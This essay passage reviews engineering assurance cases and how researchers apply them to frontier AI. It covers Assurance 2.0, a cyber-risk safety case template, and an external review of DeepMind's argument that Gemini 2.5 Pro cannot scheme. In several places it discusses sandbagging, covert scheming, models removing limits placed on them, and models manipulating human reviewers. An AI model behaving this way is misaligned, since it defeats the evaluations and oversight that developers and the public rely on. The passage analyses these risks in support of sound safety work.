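Bloomfield and Rushby reply that some doubt always remains. They consider a case indefeasible when its authors have examined the remaining doubts and consciously decided to accept them. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they want engineers to record those decisions. This makes the standard usable but weaker than the word "indefeasible" suggests, because it measures how thoroughly people searched for doubts and how openly they accepted the ones they found. Two careful teams could examine the same system and disagree about which risks to accept, and logic could not settle their disagreement.

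### The Clarissa tools

Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas built Clarissa, software for Assurance 2.0, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Clarissa extends Adelard's ASCE software. Engineers label the object, property and environment in each claim, and Clarissa turns the case into logical rules and checks it for contradictions and gaps.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, explain the need for semantic analysis with an example assurance case for the claim that a student called Tim is a safe driver. The case claims that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial mentions a minor one that never reached the official record. A tool that checks only the argument's structure would miss the conflict. The team tried Clarissa on an open-source drone. *Assuring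 Transformative Technologies* describes how the team also used the tools on HARDENS, a reactor protection project of the US nuclear regulator.

### Eight steps for a critical system

In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute held a conference in Berkeley on frontier AI safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies state which dangers they will look for and how they will respond. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, gave that audience a summary of how engineers build something like an autopilot:

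1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the pilots.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft at a set altitude.
3. Look for hazards, such as an unwanted dive.
4. Set safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
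8. Write the assurance case.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an extreme example of failure at step 5, where the requirements are wrong. The engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Rushby had earlier blamed wrong requirements for airliner incidents.

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, since nobody knows in detail how a trained model works. A general-purpose model makes steps 1 to 5 difficult as well, because its developer doesn't know what people will use it for.

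The early steps cover the whole system because hazards lie in its surroundings. For this reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. The system boundary should also include the people who use an AI service and the infrastructure that delivers it. Even if the model is sound, a bad software update can do widespread harm, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

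### Why testing is not enough, and what guards can do

Developers mostly assess AI models from the outside, through sample questions, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence, because no theory connects what they measure to anything useful. If a red team spends 200 hours failing to get a model's help with a weapon, a theory is needed to get from the measured claim that this team failed to the useful claim that determined users will fail too.

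The most critical systems need failure rates of around one in a billion per hour. Engineers reach these rates with different methods from those they use for everyday products, and Bloomfield and Rushby think more effort with the everyday methods wouldn't be enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly propose trusting the AI less. In their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), they argue for surrounding it with guards and other layers of defence, so that no single failure causes an accident. A guard is useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it, and it can work with very little information. A vet can tell a good deal about an animal from its temperature, breathing and heart rate, and a reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow.

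But a guard that checks a self-driving car must recognise what is on the road, and probably needs machine learning to do so. Engineers can use a different model for the guard than for the car, but they can't assume the two will fail independently. The second model probably makes the car safer, but nobody can say by how much.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of architectures like these in any of the company or national frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They made an exception for "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues to verify an AI system against a formal specification and a model of the world, but thought it covered only three of the eight steps and left out hazard analysis.

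### Harm from "fairly good" AI

Companies that signed commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 focused on extreme risks. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted equal attention for what they call AFGI (artificial "fairly good" or "fairly general" intelligence). Employers might replace people with systems that are only just good enough. Workers who rely on mediocre tools might do their own jobs worse, and large amounts of mediocre information might reduce trust in institutions. These harms don't require a malicious user. A small harm can also become intolerable when a service repeats it on a vast scale.

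Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) went further in a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They called the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and urged policymakers to regulate deployed systems instead. They argued that training suppresses a model's bad outputs imperfectly because the model has a huge number of rare defects. They also considered existential threats remote and thought the policy attention paid to them was a distraction.

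That forecast dates from October 2025, and the case for guards does not depend on it. They also said that even an unlikely existential threat would call for massive assurance, which simple tests and protections inside the model cannot supply. That point becomes more pressing if the forecast is wrong.

### What would a guard enforce?

Engineers can write down a reactor's limits, but a general-purpose model has no single specification for a guard to enforce, because it may draft a contract, answer a chemistry question and operate somebody's computer within an hour. A correct answer may also cause harm if it is given to the wrong person. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases grew up around systems with fixed specifications, whereas developers discover what an AI system can do as they go. It calls for cases that change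 with those discoveries and use statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation alongside deduction.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models, whose surroundings and possible safeguards are usually unknown. In 2025 they added that for many office tasks it is hard even to say what a correct answer would be. Conventional software can check some of a model's work, but other checks will need more AI.

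They propose choosing a range of representative applications and taking each through the eight steps, so that developers learn which hazards arise and whether their assurance methods could cope with them. For instance, a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can list the ways a summary might harm someone and decide who will check it.

This seems to be their most useful request to AI companies, because it replaces one question about a model with several that engineers know how to approach. But it leaves a gap of the kind they criticise elsewhere, because sound cases for ten applications do not show that an eleventh is safe, and there is no theory yet of how to choose the ten. The hospital's case also would not show whether the developer should release the model's weights, since anyone could then use the model for anything.

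### Would AI write better cases?

In a spring talk titled *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished people who produce good cases despite struggling from people who produce them because they struggle. A machine should take over the struggle if it is only paperwork, but if people come to understand the system by struggling with the case, a machine that writes it may remove the main benefit.

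In one of two experiments, Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and back. It reproduced 101 directly and kept the meaning of another 148, but altered or lost the meaning of 36. In one of those, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" came back as just "complexities". Translating back exposes many such errors, but misses any mistake in the first translation that the second repeats.

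In the other experiment, Gemini and ChatGPT each searched for defeaters in the HARDENS project. Bloomfield used the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number of defeaters, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many appear in both of two catches. From a list of about 40 defeaters, the method suggested a total of about 70. He did not take the figure seriously, partly because models trained on similar text are not independent. If they tend to find the same things, the true total is higher than the estimate. Neither model found the defeater he thought most important, though they found the general class it belonged to.

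Newer models may well do better on both tasks, but Bloomfield's larger worry would remain. He found the process persuasive and "somewhat addictive", and thought it could displace actual thinking.

Bloomfield has since tried to make understanding something an assessor can examine. In *Understanding* (2026), he draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding a subject means being able to both recite an account of it and use that account. He wants engineers to write an "Understanding Basis" before a critical decision, arguing that the people involved understand enough to make it. Each participant would also state what they understand and which doubts they still have. Reviewers might have to find errors planted in a machine-written case, or defend the case after losing access to the AI.

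The paper also returns to the weakness in indefeasibility. Borrowing from Hannah Arendt, Bloomfield warns that people force unprecedented events into old categories, and that disasters follow when they dismiss whatever doesn't fit as impossible. He suggests writing defeaters to resist this habit, but has not yet worked out how, and he calls the whole scheme preliminary.

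## How far do safety cases for frontier AI draw on this work?

Other researchers began drafting safety cases for frontier AI while Bloomfield and Rushby were still setting out what they wanted from AI companies. Bloomfield's influence is clearest in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published in November 2024 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. In it, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. They single out the 2021 templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, which they say "have influenced our approach to structuring an AI safety case".

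### What the cyber template borrowed

The template is an inability argument, that is, an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues wrote it in CAE and relied mainly on two of the five building blocks, decomposition and substitution, citing Bloomfield and Netkachova for both. They attached side-claims to the steps and marked defeaters, an idea they credit to the 2021 templates.

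They first divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a data analyst who has $1,000, a few weeks and no security training uses the model to look for weaknesses in a country's critical infrastructure. The model fails the test if it lets the analyst perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer checks the easiest scenarios first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

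Nobody can let a novice attack a real power grid to find out, so the argument needs a substitution:

- **Claim about the world:** the model is poor at finding weaknesses in real systems.
- **Claim about a test:** the model fails a suite of exercises in finding weaknesses.
- **Side-claim:** the exercises and the test conditions represent the real world well enough.

The exercises are "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must find a random string hidden in a target system. This step has the same form as testing a copy of the reactor's shutdown software on a rig, but its side-claim is much harder to support. An engineer can check that two copies of a program are identical, whereas Goemans and colleagues have to rely on expert opinion and on experiments that measure how people of different skill levels score on the exercises. They admit that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motives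 and constraints.

A low score can also mislead. The testers may not have tried hard enough, since better prompts, added tools and further training can greatly improve a model's performance. Commercial pressure may lead them to choose tasks the model does badly on. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Novel attacks are even harder to address because nobody can list them in advance. Under the template, the developer watches for them after release, revises the safety case when one appears, and takes the model offline if necessary. Two of the template's defeaters are that harm may occur before the monitors can react and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product.

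Bloomfield's work supplied the form of this argument but much less of its content. The scenarios came mostly from the AI Safety Institute's advice and from research on protecting AI models from theft. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE over GSN because CAE diagrams are simpler for newcomers. They also warn that older work on safety cases offers "only a foundational methodology", which may not transfer well to frontier AI.

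Their reference list includes three works by Bloomfield: the 2014 paper on the blocks, the 2021 templates, and the 2024 report with Rushby on dependability. They mention the last only as related reading, along with Khlaaf's 2023 framework. No title in the list contains the terms "Assurance 2.0" or "security-informed safety". They also thank Bloomfield and 22 other people for feedback, but do not say what he suggested.

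### How much confidence would the template need?

Goemans and colleagues left two problems for later research: how confident a developer should be in each claim, and how to deal with defeaters systematically. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0 to address both in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Bloomfield did not co-write the paper, which came from an AI governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact.

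They expanded a small part of the branch on novel attacks. Its claim is that at most seven days will pass before the developer detects a new kind of AI-enabled attack and takes the model offline. Three subclaims support it:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The model goes offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

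Each subclaim needs evidence and a side-claim, and the decomposition needs a side-claim of its own, which makes seven components. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence in the whole and is equally confident, with probability p, in each component. Multiplying the confidences gives

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

and subtracting the total doubt from one gives

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

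Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component, and this is a fragment of a much larger case.

The multiplication assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues say that the subtraction does too, but subtracting the sum of the doubts gives a lower bound on confidence even without that assumption. They doubt that independence holds here, since the same budget and people may support all three subclaims. If a developer were 95% confident in each component, multiplying would give about 70% overall. The true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how much the components' possible failures overlap.

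The 99.3% figure comes from arithmetic and would apply equally to seven claims about a reactor. The difficulty particular to AI would be justifying such confidence in a claim that monitors will catch every novel attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim might help.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to produce the estimates. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them after feedback, but with language models as the experts. The models judged how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. They put seven between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model could resist attempts to draw out its abilities through further training. Ten runs gave similar answers, which shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it could make the same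 mistake each time.

The most serious difficulty for Barrett and colleagues is residual risk. Assurance 2.0 lets engineers accept a doubt once they have assessed the risk it leaves. If the doubt is whether monitors will notice an attack nobody has yet imagined, the engineers can hardly estimate how much harm that attack would do. Barrett and colleagues propose a further category of "contextual doubt" for uncertainties outside the developer's control, and more effort on making systems resilient, but neither proposal supplies that estimate.

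### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett led a second trial, and this time Bloomfield contributed to the method and the writing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

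The review team's six members each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and of the setting it is running in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

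H ⇒ (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the case depends on whether the premises are true and what their terms mean. To support the second premise, DeepMind gave the model tasks that stand in for real scheming. Some tested whether it could act without its overseers noticing, and others tested whether it could use knowledge of its own situation to remove limits placed on it. DeepMind published the tests so that others could run them.

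#### What was the claim about?

The reviewers could not tell how much harm counted as severe. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and left the exact threshold to society. In CAE terms, the case was missing a concretion. The reviewers themselves defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

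They also could not tell whether the claim covered the bare model or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps to maintain Android, Chrome and Search could do damage in far more ways than one confined to a research group.

The reviewers also asked how long the case would stay valid. A model is more useful if it can plan and understand its own situation, so the developer is working to create some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observations would show that the case was no longer valid.

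#### Two accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind supported its first premise by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to cause sabotage. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples to support this argument, and offered two counter-examples.

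In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change made through a privileged channel got past ordinary checks without anyone having to be stealthy.

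The CrowdStrike example is the better one, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, though, and someone who plants a harmful change on purpose needs at least some stealth to make it look innocent. But making a change look like an honest mistake might not take the stealth of a top human, and that is enough to put DeepMind's first premise in doubt.

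#### What the tests supported

The reviewers then weighed the test results with the reasoning behind Assurance 2.0's confirmation measures, but gave their answers in words instead of numbers:

| Ability | Narrow claim: the model does not reliably show it on these tests | Broad claim: the model lacks it to the degree that matters in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate support | Weak support |
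| Basic situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

DeepMind needs the broad claim to hold for at least one of the two abilities. The gap between the columns is the same gap that Bloomfield and Rushby describe between something measured and something useful.

The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence.

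#### Three counter-cases

The team also wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they object to using tests to show that a model lacks an ability. They argue that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that a deployed model might have tools and accumulated information that the tested one lacked. They also argue that testing a model from the outside can never be enough for such a critical decision. They cite Bloomfield and Rushby's own report for this claim, so their agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is not independent support for it.

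The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind had not specified how people would oversee the model in practice. The comparison with employees is weak because a model can work faster than people can check, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers also get tired, trust machines too readily, and can be manipulated by what they read.

In the third counter-case, the team argues that testing a product cannot justify deploying it without evidence about the organisation and process that produced it. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require such evidence. This counter-case draws most on older industries, and DeepMind could answer much of it by publishing more about its organisation and processes.

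#### How much did the method contribute?

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, but it may have been only research. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the reviewers could not determine whether anyone relied on it when deciding to release the model. DeepMind may also have had hazard analyses and system descriptions that it did not publish. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the case and attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field.

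It is also hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 added. The reviewers report that many of their later findings were already evident when they first read the case individually, before any structured analysis. They had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have helped, but members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more. The trial shows that a small outside team can use Assurance 2.0 to produce specific and mostly persuasive objections. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, so the trial doesn't show whether another careful method would have found as many.

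As evidence of influence, the review also counts for less than the cyber template, because Bloomfield helped to carry it out.

### Citation and shared ancestry

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly for using safety cases in company policy and regulation. Two of its five authors, Marie Davidsen Buhl and Jonas Schuett, also worked on the cyber template. The paper cites Bloomfield on three topics that are not central to its argument: using templates to reduce costs, defeaters, and ways to model uncertainty, for which it also cites several others.

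Buhl and colleagues took their definition of a safety case from the 2007 version of the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56. This may link their work indirectly to Bloomfield's, since a few years earlier Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra had described putting their ideas into a new version of that standard. But others worked on the standard too, and Buhl and colleagues do not trace the definition back any further.

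York's influence is easier to see. Buhl and colleagues cite Adelard's manual for the CAE meaning of "argument" but adopt the GSN meaning. They base their idea of a case's scope on Tim Kelly's definition of context, and cite him again on objectives, arguments and evidence. Within about a month, Buhl and Schuett used York's terms in one paper and Adelard's notation in another, which suggests they chose whichever suited the task.

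Safety cases for frontier AI also depart from both traditions. Adelard insisted that a safety case holds for a particular use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues accept that a frontier model may be released to a huge number of people for open-ended use, though they concede that developers may have to narrow the setting as models become more capable. Khlaaf's objection to assessing a model apart from a specific use applies here.

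York researchers have since joined the debate with *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which sets out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Ibrahim Habli was one of the York authors who had earlier found little evidence that safety cases work. All three belong to York's centre for training researchers in safe AI, and Phillip Morgan also works at the university's law school. Frontier developers can therefore learn about safety cases from York without going through Adelard or City.

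### What developers do now

AI companies have moved towards safety cases, but mostly treat them as a goal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both expressed interest by late 2024, according to Goemans and colleagues. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, OpenAI said, this documentation would amount to a safety case. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model behaves in unintended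 ways.

OpenAI's idea of requiring the argument during training resembles Bishop and Bloomfield's 1998 advice to write the safety case alongside the design. But that advice is standard across the field, and Buhl and colleagues gave it to AI developers in 2024, citing Kelly. So the resemblance alone can't show where OpenAI got it.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It describes layers of defence over a model's life, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. Bloomfield and Rushby had urged AI developers to use layered defences, but almost any nuclear or aviation engineer would give the same advice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI cites emerging standards for managing AI risk as a source for its approach.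 These include ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, also carried out outside reviews of two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett and colleagues describe these reviews as the closest work to their own. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected DeepMind's case early and asked for the missing system description and risk analysis before spending months on the rest.
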